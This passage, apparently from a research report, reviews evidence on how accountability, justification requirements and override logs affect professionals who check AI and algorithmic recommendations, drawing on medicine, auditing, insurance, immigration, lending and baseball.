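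*Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy nor strategy use* found no benefit on either kind of task. Having to justify their judgments on randomly selected trials made participants less confident in those judgments but no more accurate, and it didn't change their method. This is discouraging for reason requirements, which also make people explain individual decisions.

Patil and colleagues doubt that the more favourable results apply to workplaces. Laboratory participants usually don't know which procedures the evaluator would approve of, so they look for an approach they could defend to anyone. Employees usually do know, because their employer has published the procedure. If a hospital counts a note as checked once the transcript has been open for thirty seconds, a doctor can meet that requirement without reading the transcript.

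The results of a long political forecasting experiment also favoured outcome accountability. In *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) asked 1,850 volunteers to estimate the chances of events such as a North Korean missile test. The volunteers answered up to 137 questions over ten months. The researchers randomly assigned each of them to be judged on accuracy, on process, or on both.

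Half of the process score came from activity records similar to those in an oversight log. Software counted how often forecasters updated their forecasts, how many links and comments they added, and how many news stories they opened. The researchers chose these measures because they had correlated with accuracy in earlier years, and did not tell the forecasters exactly which ones counted. The other half of the score came from trained forecasters' ratings of the written explanations.

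The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between the forecast and what happened. A 75% forecast for an event that occurs scores 0.25² + 0.25² = 0.125, a 50% forecast scores 0.5, and a perfect forecast scores 0. The averaged forecasts scored 0.28 for the group judged on accuracy, 0.33 for the group judged on process, and 0.30 for the group judged on both. A group with no accountability scored 0.41, but the researchers had recruited it separately and given it no training, so that comparison is weaker.

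Even a well-designed score for how forecasters worked led to less accurate forecasts than scoring their answers. But forecasters who were held accountable for their process wrote explanations that were more useful to other forecasters, which is a reason for an employer to collect explanations even if they don't improve the decision at hand.

Reviewers would find it harder to benefit from outcome accountability than forecasters did. The forecasters received a new accuracy score about three times a month, whereas a doctor may never learn that a note they signed left out an allergy. An employer would have to create this feedback by planting errors for reviewers to find or having their work independently rechecked.

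Outcome scores also encourage manipulation. Tetlock and Mellers describe how managers at the food company H. J. Heinz, who earned bonuses only if profits rose each year, shifted the timing of shipments and payments to ensure the increase. They warn that intelligence analysts could raise their accuracy scores by making more easy predictions. Reviewers who can choose their own cases could likewise pick easy ones.

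### Accountability and automation bias

Much of the research on accountability and automation uses a simplified flight simulator. In *Automation*, Skitka had 80 undergraduates keep a symbol on a moving target while watching gauges and a map, without any added accountability. Half had an automated aid that told them when to respond. The aid failed to announce six of 100 events, and students with it missed an average of 2.4 of those six, compared with 0.2 for students without it. The aid also gave six wrong instructions, and students followed an average of 3.9 of them, although they knew that the gauges, unlike the aid, were always right.

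Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) then tested whether accountability would help. Students who had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions showed less automation bias, a finding that Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) also note in their review of earlier work, *Check the box!*. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* reports a similar result from an experiment in which 52 undergraduates identified targets in a simulated combat task, using an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less accurate aid made more errors, but this difference disappeared among those the researchers held accountable.

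Professional pilots responded differently. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that imposing accountability on them in a flight simulation did not significantly change their performance, but how accountable they said they felt did matter. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World*, a 1996 NASA abstract, reports that both students and pilots who felt more accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors.

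That association doesn't show that feeling accountable caused the checking, since conscientious people may both feel more accountable and check more. But the result for pilots is probably a better guide to doctors and lawyers than the results for students. A student in a simulator has nothing at stake until the researcher says that someone will ask questions. A pilot, like a doctor, already has a licence to lose and years of training in taking responsibility, so being reminded that they are accountable may add little.

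Kupfer and colleagues ran an experiment much closer to AI review. Participants used a dashboard that showed an AI system's recommendations to choose suitable job applicants. The researchers gave some participants only general information, warned others that the system could make errors, and told the rest that they were responsible for the decision. Participants warned about errors checked the applicants' details more thoroughly, and those who checked more chose better applicants. Telling participants that they were responsible did not increase checking.

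This result counts against policies that mainly remind professionals that they answer for the output. It doesn't contradict Lerner and Tetlock, because being responsible is different from expecting a particular person to ask questions. It does suggest that an employer would do better to tell reviewers what the software gets wrong. Similarly, in an earlier flight study that Kupfer and colleagues cite, people who had learned about automation bias and been encouraged to verify did better than people who only saw a prompt to verify. Adding a second crew member made no difference.

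Accountability can even make people rely more on software. Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla (2023), in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, asked members of the public to imagine that they owned a particular house and to estimate its value. Some needed the figure to decide whether to sell. Others had to report it on an application for a business loan, where they could expect somebody to question it. After making a first estimate, they saw one from either an algorithm or an estate agent and could then revise their own. The researchers measured reliance by the weight of advice:

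weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If someone first says $300,000, sees advice of $340,000 and settles on $330,000, they have moved three quarters of the way to the advice, so its weight is 0.75. When the researchers gave no accuracy rate for the algorithm, people gave its advice more weight if they had to report the value to someone else. In a follow-up experiment, people told to be objective preferred the algorithm to the human more strongly than people told to be accurate did. This suggests that those who had to report a value may have given the algorithm's advice more weight because its figure seemed easier to defend.

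The researchers had not predicted this result, and the participants were not professionals. But the same motive could easily affect a loan officer or a junior doctor. If an AI tool labels a scan normal and the log will show who disagreed, agreeing looks like the objective choice. The reviewer may also feel that the software would share the blame for an error, as some managers seemed to feel in the "AI employee" experiment.

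The conflict with the flight studies may come from what people could check. The students had gauges that were always right, so anyone worried about being questioned could protect themselves by checking them. The imaginary homeowners had only photographs and the prices of similar houses, so they could not have found the true value however careful they were. If this explanation is correct, reviewers who know they are recorded should verify more when the source is at hand, as with a citation or an invoice, and defer more to the AI when they have only their own judgment to set against it.

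A trial under way should help to separate these effects. Dharanikota and Ilango (2026), in *Trust, Accountability, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice*, have registered two experiments of about 400 people each, in which participants use an AI tool to forecast product demand. The second will separately vary who bears the blame for errors, whether anyone monitors performance, and whether users can challenge the AI's output. The trial is due to finish in December 2027 and has not reported any results.

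### Auditors who raise a suspicion and find nothing

An auditor who notices something odd in a company's accounts has a choice much like the reviewer's. Accepting the figures is quick, while investigating takes time, may annoy the client and often turns up an innocent explanation. Auditing firms say they want staff to investigate, and researchers have run experiments, none involving AI, to test whether supervisors reward those who do.

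In the original 2016 study, Brazel, Jackson, Schaefer and Stewart asked 96 audit seniors to evaluate a fictional junior called Sam. Sam had found an inconsistency in a manufacturer's revenue, done extra testing and gone over budget. Some seniors read that the tests had uncovered a significant misstatement. Others read that the accounts were correct and that the inconsistency arose because the company had moved some operations overseas. Sam had the same evidence and did the same work in both versions.

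Brazel, Maksymov and Schaefer (2019), in *The Outcome Effect and Professional Skepticism*, repeated the experiment with 89 more experienced seniors from two large firms. On a scale from −5 to +5, where zero meant that Sam had met expectations, the seniors gave Sam an average rating of 3.26 if the tests found a misstatement and 1.65 if they did not. The original experiment produced similar averages of 3.18 and 1.69. Researchers call this an outcome effect, because the result changes how people judge a decision that was equally sensible either way.

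Sam's rating stayed above zero in both versions, so the seniors didn't consider the fruitless investigation a failure. But the 1.6-point gap could matter if a firm ranks juniors against each other for promotion, and investigations are likely to find nothing where most accounts are correct.

The 2019 study also tested something close to a requirement to give reasons. For about half of the seniors, the budget file explained what had made Sam suspicious and what extra work Sam had done. The explanation made the seniors more likely to see the overspending as a normal cost of the audit, but it did not significantly improve Sam's rating. In *Research Insights—Auditor Professional Skepticism Part I*, Schaefer and Brazel add that the outcome effect persisted even when the evaluator had approved the extra work in advance.

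A reviewer who overrides a correct AI output has, like Sam, slowed the work down without finding an error, and a written reason may protect them less than they hope. The log makes their position worse because it records the mistaken override under their name, whereas an error they accepted may never be discovered.

Schaefer and Brazel also describe a survey in which auditors said that inspections by the regulator and reviews of their working papers made them more sceptical, while pressure to stay within budget and excessive documentation made them less so. These are auditors' own impressions, but they fit the experiments, in which expecting an informed colleague to examine the work helped and having to fill in forms to satisfy an inspector did not.

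Rewarding people for justified suspicions that come to nothing, an obvious remedy, can backfire. *Do Rewards Encourage Professional Skepticism?* (Brazel, Leiby and Schaefer, 2022) reports three experiments in which auditors who received such a reward treated it as unexpected luck and became more cautious about risking it. On later tasks they were less sensitive to warning signs and less willing to tell their managers about serious ones. When a supervisor rewarded such work consistently, auditors became less afraid of the risk and more sceptical. A hospital that praises doctors for careful but mistaken overrides might therefore do more harm than one that says nothing, unless the praise is routine.

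Supervisors can reward the wrong behaviour without being biased. *Over-Accountability* (Gersen and Stephenson, 2023) shows that a fully rational but poorly informed supervisor will sometimes reward bad actions and penalise good ones, in which case holding people accountable makes their decisions worse. The paper is about citizens and presidents, but the argument also applies to managers and reviewers. A manager who can see the delays that overrides cause, but not the errors that reviewers accept, has reason to favour staff who seldom object. Better information would correct that manager's judgement, but it might not correct that of Sam's evaluators, who knew exactly what Sam had done and why.

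### A simple model of the reviewer's choice

Some arithmetic shows how these pressures combine. The model below is an illustration with invented numbers, measured in arbitrary units of trouble for the reviewer. Let

- *q* be the chance that the AI output is wrong,
- *A* the cost to the reviewer of accepting an error,
- *B* the cost to the reviewer of a mistaken override, and
- *c* the cost of writing a reason, which the software demands only for overrides.

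Suppose first that the reviewer has no time to check further. Accepting the output costs them *qA* on average. Overriding it costs *c* for the reason, plus *B* if the output was right after all, which makes *c* + (1 − *q*)*B*. Overriding is therefore cheaper when

*q* > (*B* + *c*) / (*A* + *B*)

| *A* | *B* | *c* | Chance of error above which overriding pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 0 | 17% |
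| 10 | 2 | 1 | 25% |
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 50% |
| 10 | 10 | 1 | 55% |

Adding a small writing task to overrides raises the threshold from 17% to 25%, so a reviewer who thinks the AI has a 20% chance of being wrong will now accept the output. The outcome effect changes *B*. If supervisors hold every mistaken override against the reviewer and *B* rises from 2 to 10, the reviewer overrides the AI only when it is more likely wrong than right.

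Some real systems require reasons only for overrides. If they required the same kind of reason for acceptances, *c* would appear on both sides and cancel out. The threshold would fall back to 17%, or to 50% if *B* is 10. *B* would still raise the threshold, so equal paperwork can't make up for supervisors who punish unsuccessful objections.

The best threshold for the patient depends on the harm each mistake does to the patient, and it can be very different from the reviewer's threshold. If an accepted error does 100 units of harm and a mistaken override does 5, overriding is better for the patient when the chance of error exceeds 5/105, or about 5%. A reviewer with a threshold of 25% will accept many outputs that they should reject. The reviewer's threshold can also be too low. If the log makes accepted errors easy to trace and *A* rises to 100, with *B* at 2 and *c* at 1, the threshold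 drops to about 3% and the reviewer rejects some outputs that they should accept. Both reviewers are being defensive, and whether they accept or reject too much depends on which mistake their employer punishes more.

Now suppose the reviewer can carry out a full check, at a cost of *e*, that always shows whether the output is right. They pay *e* every time and write a reason only when they find an error, so checking costs *e* + *qc* on average. Accepting the output unread still costs *qA*. Checking is cheaper when

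*q* > *e* / (*A* − *c*)

With *e* at 0.5, *c* at 1 and *A* at 10, checking is worthwhile if more than 5.6% of outputs are wrong. If the AI improves until only 2% are wrong, checking is worthwhile only if *A* exceeds 26. At an error rate of 0.2%, *A* would have to exceed 251. More accurate AI therefore weakens the motive to check, even if the remaining errors are just as dangerous.

Real checks also miss errors. If a check finds only a third of them, as in the experiment with drafted replies to patients, the reviewer does the same work for a third of the benefit, and at an error rate of 2% *A* would have to exceed 76. Requiring a reason for every acceptance lowers the required value of *A* only from 26 to 25 with a perfect check, because a reviewer can write "reviewed and agreed" without reading anything. A more demanding requirement might work better, such as having a doctor mark the line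 of the transcript that supports each drug dose. Accepting the note would then take almost as much work as checking it, so skipping the check would save little.

The model leaves out a lot. Most doctors don't want to harm their patients, and this adds to *A* even when nobody keeps a log. Reviewers also don't know *q* exactly, and they may underestimate it after months of accurate drafts. People under time pressure rely more on habit than on calculation. The model is most useful for predicting the direction in which a rule change will push reviewers, and it is poor at predicting the size of the effect.

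It also helps compare ways to strengthen the motive to check. *A* depends on the penalty for accepting an error and the chance that anyone discovers it. Suppose the penalty is 100 and someone discovers one accepted error in ten, so *A* is 10. To raise *A* above 26 by discovering more errors, an employer would have to recheck about 18% of all accepted outputs. If the AI's error rate then fell from 2% to 1%, the employer would have to recheck about 46%.

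Seeding errors would take far less work than rechecking, because the employer knows about every seeded error that a reviewer misses. If missing one carried the same penalty of 100, planting an error in about one of every 300 outputs would give reviewers as much reason to check as rechecking 18% of their work. But a penalty that large would probably also cause more false alarms. The employer would have to count these without punishing each one.

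## What happened where overrides were recorded and judged

In a large American trial, doctors prescribed fewer needless antibiotics when they had to write down a reason for each prescription. When two Saudi hospitals asked doctors why they had overridden drug warnings, the doctors typed thousands of entries such as "CCCC". Employers and regulators also use override records to judge insurance staff and loan officers, sometimes in ways that could make it risky for them to disagree with the software.

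Very little of this evidence concerns generative AI. The antibiotic trial enforced a medical guideline, and the drug warnings came from fixed rules. The insurance and lending cases mostly involve statistical predictions.

### Written reasons for antibiotic prescriptions

Antibiotics don't help with colds, flu or most cases of bronchitis, but doctors often prescribe them anyway. *Effect of Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing Among Primary Care Practices* (Meeker, Linder and colleagues, 2016) tested three ways to reduce this. The researchers enrolled 248 clinicians at 47 practices in Boston and Los Angeles and randomly assigned each practice to none, one, two or all three for 18 months. All the clinicians also received education on the prescribing guidelines.

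The first method was a window that prompted clinicians for a written justification when they ordered an antibiotic for a respiratory infection. The justification then appeared in the patient's record, where colleagues could read it. If the clinician left the box empty, the record showed that they had given no justification. Clinicians could avoid both entries by cancelling the prescription. The second method was a window that suggested other treatments, and the third was a regular email that showed clinicians whether they were among the "top performers" with the fewest inappropriate prescriptions.

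The table shows the share of visits that ended in an antibiotic prescription when the guideline advised against one.

| Method | Start of trial | Month 18 | Extra fall compared with controls | A year after the trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Education only (controls) | 24.1% | 13.1% | – | 11.8% |
| Suggested alternatives | 22.1% | 6.1% | 5.0 points, not significant | 8.8% |
| Written justification | 23.2% | 5.2% | 7.0 points | 10.2% |
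| Comparison with peers | 19.9% | 3.7% | 5.2 points | 6.3% |

The rate fell by 18 points among clinicians who had to justify their prescriptions, but also by 11 points among the controls. Much of the improvement would probably have happened without the prompt, perhaps because of the education or because clinicians knew researchers were watching.

Requiring a written justification had a significant effect (7 points) and suggesting alternatives did not (5 points), although both interrupted the clinician. Being answerable for the reason may therefore matter more than the interruption, but the estimates are close enough that the difference could be due to chance. *Electronic Health Record Nudges and Health Care Quality and Outcomes*, a systematic review, also reports more appropriate prescribing with justification prompts than with suggested alternatives. Across all kinds of prompts, its results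 were mixed, with only four of 12 patient safety measures improving outright.

The benefit of written justifications faded after the researchers turned off the prompts. Infection Control Today's *Effect of Stopping Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing* (2017) reports that the inappropriate prescribing rate among clinicians who had received the prompts rose from 6.1% to 10.2% over the next year, while the rate among controls fell from 14.2% to 11.8%. (These starting figures differ slightly from the month-18 figures in the table because the follow-up estimated them separately.) The difference between the two groups was no longer significant, but clinicians who had received peer comparisons still had a lower rate than controls. The prompts evidently influenced individual decisions without creating a lasting habit, so an employer who wants the same effect from an oversight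 log may have to keep it running.

The trial's prompt made clinicians more likely to follow a recommendation, which was good for patients because the recommendation was nearly always right. The same prompt might not improve the review of AI outputs, because having to justify an override could discourage reviewers from rejecting outputs that are wrong.

### Attempts to repeat the result

*Effect of Different Interventions to Help Primary Care Clinicians* (Kraemer, Althouse and colleagues, 2022) adapted the method for opioid painkillers. The trial covered 48 practices and 22,616 patients who had new pain, mostly in the back, joints or muscles, and had not received an opioid for a year. All the clinicians saw a short guideline when they ordered an opioid. Some practices also required a written justification, some sent monthly emails comparing clinicians with their peers, and some did both.

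Requiring a justification had no clear effect. After adjustment, the odds of prescribing an opioid were 26% lower with the requirement than without it, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 54% lower to 18% higher. The researchers had planned for a prescribing rate of about 20%, but the rate was 4.2% even in the control group, which left little room for improvement and made any effect harder to detect.

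The opioid prompt was also weaker than the antibiotic one. The committees that oversaw the health systems' software asked the researchers not to mark a record when the clinician gave no justification, so leaving the box blank had no visible consequence. This may explain the weaker result, but the trials differed in too many other ways to be sure.

The odds of prescribing opioids were about 40% lower at practices assigned to the peer-comparison emails, but the gap was just as large in the months before anyone received one. This casts doubt on Kraemer and colleagues' conclusion that the emails reduced prescriptions. Those practices may have prescribed fewer opioids from the start, and the researchers lacked the reliable earlier data to check.

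A third trial had better results. In *Reducing Care Overuse in Older Patients Using Professional Norms and Accountability*, Persell, Petito and colleagues (2024) tested alerts that warned clinicians of possible harms and appealed to their concern for their reputation. According to HealthDay's *Clinician Decision Support Can Reduce Unspecified Testing in Primary Care* (2024), older patients at practices with the alerts had fewer unnecessary prostate and urine tests and less overtreatment of diabetes than those at practices that received only education. The alerts combined several messages, so the trial can't show how much accountability contributed.

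Some effects again lasted longer than others. HealthDay's *Effect of Behavioral Intervention on Reducing Care Overuse in Seniors Not Sustained* (2025) reports that urine testing stayed lower after the alerts stopped, but prostate testing did not.

All three trials enforced guidelines. *Machine Learning Prediction and Reducing Overdoses With Electronic Health Record Nudges (mPROVEN)* describes a newer trial that comes closer to AI review. A machine-learning model identifies patients with an elevated risk of overdose, and clinicians who order certain risky prescriptions for these patients are asked to justify the order. The published protocol contains no results. But the trial will test whether clinicians respond to a warning about a patient, not whether they notice when the model has misjudged the risk.

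### Reasons that clear an alert

For many years, hospital software has prompted clinicians to explain their overrides. When a doctor orders a drug, the software checks the order against fixed rules about allergies, doses and dangerous combinations. If it finds a problem, it displays an alert. The doctor can then change the order or override the alert, often by choosing a reason from a menu.

Doctors have already chosen the drug when one of these alerts appears, so overriding it means carrying on as planned, whereas with an AI-drafted note the easy course is to accept the draft. The high override rates for drug alerts are therefore no reason to expect that doctors will readily override an AI, but the recorded reasons do show what people write when they must give a reason before moving on to the next task.

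Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013), in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, examined 24,849 drug interaction alerts at 36 primary care practices in Boston. The practices had already removed many unimportant alerts, but clinicians still overrode 60% of the rest. The researchers picked the 62 clinicians with the highest override rates and reviewed eight overrides by each. They judged 68% of these appropriate. Most of the others exposed patients to a risk of serious harm, such as a sharp fall in blood pressure.

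The researchers then compared the stated reasons with what the clinicians did next. The most common reason was "Will monitor as recommended", which commits the clinician to a follow-up such as a blood test. Clinicians did the monitoring after only 43 (35.5%) of the 121 appropriate overrides with this reason. Those who said they would adjust the dose followed through more often, in 21 of 35 cases (60%).

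Some clinicians may have meant to order the test and forgotten. Others may have chosen the reason because it was the first plausible one on the menu. The log looks the same in either case. An auditor who relied on the log alone would believe that about three times as many patients were being monitored as actually were.

A missing reason was also a poor indicator of a bad decision. In 80 cases clinicians chose "Other" and typed nothing, but the researchers found a possible justification in the patient's notes for 70 of them, usually that the patient had taken both drugs together before. These clinicians may have known why they were overriding the alert and seen no point in typing it. A manager who looked only at overrides without a reason would have missed the clinicians who promised monitoring that never took place.

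In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, clinicians made similar promises when they overrode alerts about treating high blood pressure in kidney patients. They overrode 742 of 1,243 alerts, and in 88% of those overrides they selected a reason saying they would repeat the measurement, review the chart or discuss the matter with the patient. Without follow-up data, nobody can tell how many of them did so.

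The records from Saudi Arabia are far larger and less informative. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues, 2022) covers 4.4 million alerts at two hospitals in Riyadh between June 2015 and December 2017. Staff overrode 95.2% of them. The recorded reason was "No Overridden Reason Selected" for 37.7% of the overrides and "Physician Approved Override", which doesn't explain why the physician approved it, for another 43.4%.

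Staff typed their own explanation in fewer than 0.5% of cases, and 68% of those 13,461 entries were meaningless letters. Some of the reasons they chose from the menu were also clearly wrong. They chose "Physician Reviewed Drug Interaction" 329,606 times but overrode only 310,096 drug interaction alerts, so they gave this reason at least 19,510 times for an alert about something else, such as a duplicate order.

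The software gave doctors little reason to take the question seriously. It produced 323 alerts for every 100 drugs ordered for inpatients. Almost 80% of all alerts warned of duplicate drugs, and a doctor could trigger several of these by combining tablets of different strengths to make one dose of warfarin. Writing a truthful reason for each override, at ten seconds each, would have taken staff nearly 12,000 hours, and someone would then have had to read 4.2 million explanations.

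Two pharmacists reviewed a sample of 307 overrides and judged 79.5% appropriate. When the alert concerned a newly recorded drug allergy, however, only 16 of 37 sampled overrides were appropriate. A hospital would most want a true reason for these overrides, but staff had learned to dismiss the same kind of window by doing so thousands of times for trivial problems.

Override rates have remained high. *Characterization and validation of electronic medical record data for pharmacoepidemiologic research* reports that clinicians overrode 98% of the 850,672 medication alerts they saw in 2023. The researchers compared the extracted override history for 65 alerts with the patients' charts and found only 88% agreement because some alerts were missing from the charts. An auditor who looked only at a patient's chart could therefore miss some overrides.

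Stricter alerts change what doctors order. At a specialty hospital described in *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (2026), mandatory alerts stopped 96.9% of the prescriptions they flagged, warnings stopped 54.2%, and reminders stopped 1%. The hospital used different alert levels for different problems, so strictness may not explain the whole difference. Strict alerts are a poor model for AI review, because a reviewer who can't override an AI's recommendation can't correct it.

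A hospital could get more useful override reasons by asking for fewer and checking some of them. If a doctor promises a blood test, the software could look for the order two weeks later and send a reminder if it is missing. Careless answers would also be less convenient because they would create another task.

### Pressure to follow a predicted length of stay

Insurance reviewers may face much stronger pressure. naviHealth, which UnitedHealth owns, developed nH Predict to predict how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital, for example in a nursing home. The tool compares the patient's age, diagnosis, living situation and physical abilities with records of past patients. It makes statistical predictions and is not generative AI.

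In November 2023, the news organisation STAT reported that UnitedHealth had pressed employees to keep patients' stays within 1% of the length nH Predict projected. Barrows and Hagood, patients suing Humana, another insurer that uses the tool, make the same allegation against it in their *Class Action Complaint* (2023). They also allege that Humana disciplined and dismissed employees who deviated from the predictions, even if the patient needed more care.

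A 1% margin would leave almost no room for judgment about an individual patient. If the tool projected a 20-day stay, 1% would be less than five hours, and one extra day would be five times the limit. If the target applied to an employee's average, a coordinator with 50 such patients could approve ten extra days in total. The coordinator could give one patient a much longer stay, but only by keeping the others close to their predictions or sending some home early.

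Such a target would make the record of overrides a measure of disobedience. A coordinator who kept a frail patient in care for good reasons would look the same as one who did so carelessly, because both would have exceeded the projection. The outcome effect would make this worse, because a patient's recovery after an extra week does not prove to the manager that the week was necessary.

Optum, the UnitedHealth subsidiary responsible for naviHealth, denies that nH Predict makes coverage decisions and describes it as a guide that helps providers and caregivers plan a patient's recovery. A spokesperson quoted in Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial* said that qualified physicians decide what is medically necessary, following Medicare guidance.

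Both accounts could be partly true. A physician may formally make every decision and still feel pressure to agree with the prediction. Unlike the Cigna doctors accused of signing denials without reading the files, an employee under a 1% target might read the whole file, conclude that the patient needs another week, and still approve only the projected stay.

Families of two deceased patients sued UnitedHealth in Minnesota in 2023. The judge dismissed several of their claims but let them argue that the company had broken its contracts, which promised that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (9 March 2026) requires UnitedHealth to produce many of its internal documents.

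Some of these documents could show whether managers punished disagreement. The company must hand over evaluation, pay and discipline records from November 2017 onward for the coordinators and medical directors who make recommendations about post-hospital care. It started using nH Predict in July 2019, so the plaintiffs can compare how it treated staff before and after. It must also produce documents from the internal board that reviews its use of AI. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota refused to order the release of the tool's source code or of every naviHealth employee's disciplinary record.

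The order does not decide whether the allegations are true. It cites a US Senate investigation that found UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-hospital care more than doubled after the company began using naviHealth and nH Predict. Pressure to follow the tool could explain the increase, but the company may also have changed other policies at the same time. A higher denial rate also doesn't show how many denials were wrong.

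Successful appeals are also an unreliable measure of wrong denials. Barrows and Hagood allege that patients win more than 90% of appeals and that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. Patients who appeal probably have stronger cases than those who don't, so the 90% figure would overstate the error rate among all denials. The 0.2% figure comes from a study of plans sold on the Affordable Care Act marketplaces, not the Medicare plans in the lawsuit.

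A judge later extended UnitedHealth's deadline for producing the documents to 29 April, according to Hilton's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial*. In May, the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) reset the deadlines for gathering evidence and for deciding whether the patients can sue as a group. In August, when the families filed the *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026), the two sides were still arguing over which defences UnitedHealth could raise.

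### Immigration officials who must explain a rejection

The UK Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to recommend which cases officials should work on and what they should do next. The Home Office describes it as rules-based, although campaigners and some news reports call it AI. Privacy International, a campaign group, obtained documents about it through freedom of information requests.

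Officials have to write an explanation when they reject certain IPIC recommendations, but not when they accept them. This gives an official with mild doubts a reason to accept the recommendation, as in the cost model from the previous section. The effect could be considerable for an official with a long queue of cases, even if each explanation takes only a minute or two.

The Home Office says it sets no targets for accepting or rejecting recommendations. If so, officials using IPIC don't face the strongest pressure alleged in the nH Predict lawsuits. Requiring officials to explain rejections also has a legitimate purpose, because their explanations can help the Home Office find faults in the tool's rules. The Home Office could also learn when officials accept bad recommendations by asking them to explain a random sample of their acceptances.

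The design alone doesn't show that officials accept too many recommendations. To find out, the Home Office could exempt a random group of officials from the requirement and have experts judge both groups' decisions without knowing which group made them. If the exempt officials rejected more recommendations and the extra rejections were mostly right, the requirement would be doing harm.

### Loan officers and credit scores

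Banks have recorded overrides for decades, and they can judge them more easily than hospitals can because a borrower eventually repays or defaults. The OCC's 1997 guidance for examiners on credit-scoring models distinguished low-side overrides, in which a loan officer approves an applicant whose score is too low, from high-side overrides, in which the officer refuses an applicant whose score is high enough.

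Override reports typically give the number of overrides of each kind and the officers' reasons. An examiner can use them to check whether a bank follows its lending policy. High-side overrides are harder to judge by their results, because an applicant who never receives a loan cannot show whether they would have repaid it. A bank may therefore learn that its officers are too generous but not that they are too strict.

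Examiners also use override records to look for discrimination. US regulators' *Interagency Fair Lending Examination Procedures* (2009) directed them to check whether lenders applied scoring systems and exceptions consistently. Suppose officers approve 12 of every 100 white applicants with failing scores but 4 of every 100 Black applicants with similar scores and finances. Each approval might have a reasonable explanation on file, and the pattern would appear only when someone compared all the decisions.

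This is a strong argument for keeping such records, but keeping them may also discourage overrides. A bank that wants to avoid questions from examiners can set a low limit on overrides, and an officer near that limit may refuse a creditworthy applicant whose score is too low.

Loan officers can also avoid recording an override by changing the score's inputs. Berg, Puri and Rocholl (2020), in *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates*, studied more than 240,000 loan applications at a large European bank that rewarded officers for the volume of loans they made. The bank's statistical score used facts such as the applicant's income. When an application failed, officers often entered different figures and ran the score again until it passed, and loans that took more attempts were more likely to default.

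The researchers could detect the manipulation because the bank's system had saved every attempt. If it had logged only the final score and decision, the officers would have appeared to follow the model. Other AI tools that rely on information from the reviewer can be manipulated in the same way. A lawyer could reword a question until a chatbot gave the answer they wanted, so a useful log would also keep the earlier questions and answers.

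Knowing that a score is coming can also improve people's work. In *The Incentive Effect of Scores* (2013), Paravisini and Schoar describe a randomised trial at a Colombian bank that lent to small businesses. Loan committees that expected to see a statistical credit score worked harder and decided more cases, even before the score arrived. One explanation is that the members knew the score would soon expose a careless judgment. This fits Lerner and Tetlock's conditions for careful thinking.

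In *Machine + Man*, Costello, Down and Mehta (2020) randomly gave some lenders a slider for adjusting an AI-generated credit model, and these lenders made better decisions than those without it. This is some of the most direct field evidence that professionals can improve on an AI if they are free to disagree with it. But the lenders had their own money at stake and could have information about a customer that the model lacked, which is not true of every reviewer.

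### Umpires under automated review

Baseball has an unusually precise record of how experts respond when a machine can publicly correct them. When a batter lets a pitch pass, the umpire behind home plate calls it a strike if it crossed an area called the strike zone, and otherwise a ball. In 2026 Major League Baseball let players challenge these calls, with a camera-based system making the final decision. The system measures the pitch's position and gives the umpire no advice beforehand, so the machine checks the human's decision, which is the reverse of most AI review.

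*When the Strike Zone Becomes Algorithmic* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4.1 million pitches from 2015 to August 2026. For each season, it estimated where umpires drew the line between balls and strikes (roughly the criterion in signal detection theory) and how sharply they drew it (roughly the sensitivity).

In 2026 the line between umpires' called balls and strikes moved inward, towards the automated strike zone, by more than expected from the earlier trend, but its sharpness stayed close to that trend. Near the edge of the zone, umpires wrongly called pitches outside it strikes 33% to 51% less often than in earlier seasons, depending on the type of pitch. The opposite error, calling a pitch inside the zone a ball, didn't fall consistently, and it rose by 36% for changeups.

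Umpires therefore made fewer errors overall, mainly because they became more reluctant to call strikes. According to Lee and colleagues, an earlier study of tennis found a similar shift. After players gained the right to challenge line calls electronically, officials made fewer mistakes on close calls but became more likely to call the ball in.

The baseball result doesn't prove that fear of exposure changed the umpires' decisions. The league redefined the strike zone in the same season, and although the researchers adjusted for this, they had no comparison group of umpires working without challenges. Players' behaviour also fits the explanation poorly. Fielding teams, which are hurt when a strike is called a ball, challenged clearly wrong calls more often than batting teams did. Umpires who only wanted to avoid public correction therefore had more reason to reduce that error, but the opposite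 error, calling a ball a strike, fell instead.

Corrections seemed to affect umpires briefly. After the system changed a ball to a strike, the umpire called a slightly larger strike zone for the rest of the game, mostly at the edge where the mistake had occurred. The researchers could not detect this change at the start of the umpire's next game. Someone reviewing AI outputs might likewise be more careful for only a few hours after learning of a missed error, so occasional feedback may do little for long-term performance.

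### Readers, reasons and penalties

| Setting | Adviser | Who reads the record | Which choice needs a reason | What the reviewer risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antibiotic trial | Guideline | Colleagues who open the patient's record | Prescribing against the guideline | Embarrassment |
| Medication alerts | Fixed rules | No regular reader in the studies above | Overriding the alert | Usually nothing |
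| nH Predict | Statistical prediction | Managers, according to the allegations | Unclear | Discipline or dismissal, according to the allegations |
| IPIC | Rules-based tool, according to the Home Office | Home Office | Rejecting certain recommendations | No accept or reject targets, according to the Home Office |
| Credit scores | Statistical prediction | The bank and its examiners | Departing from the score | Depends on the bank's limits |
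| Baseball | None before the call | Players and spectators | None | Public reversal |

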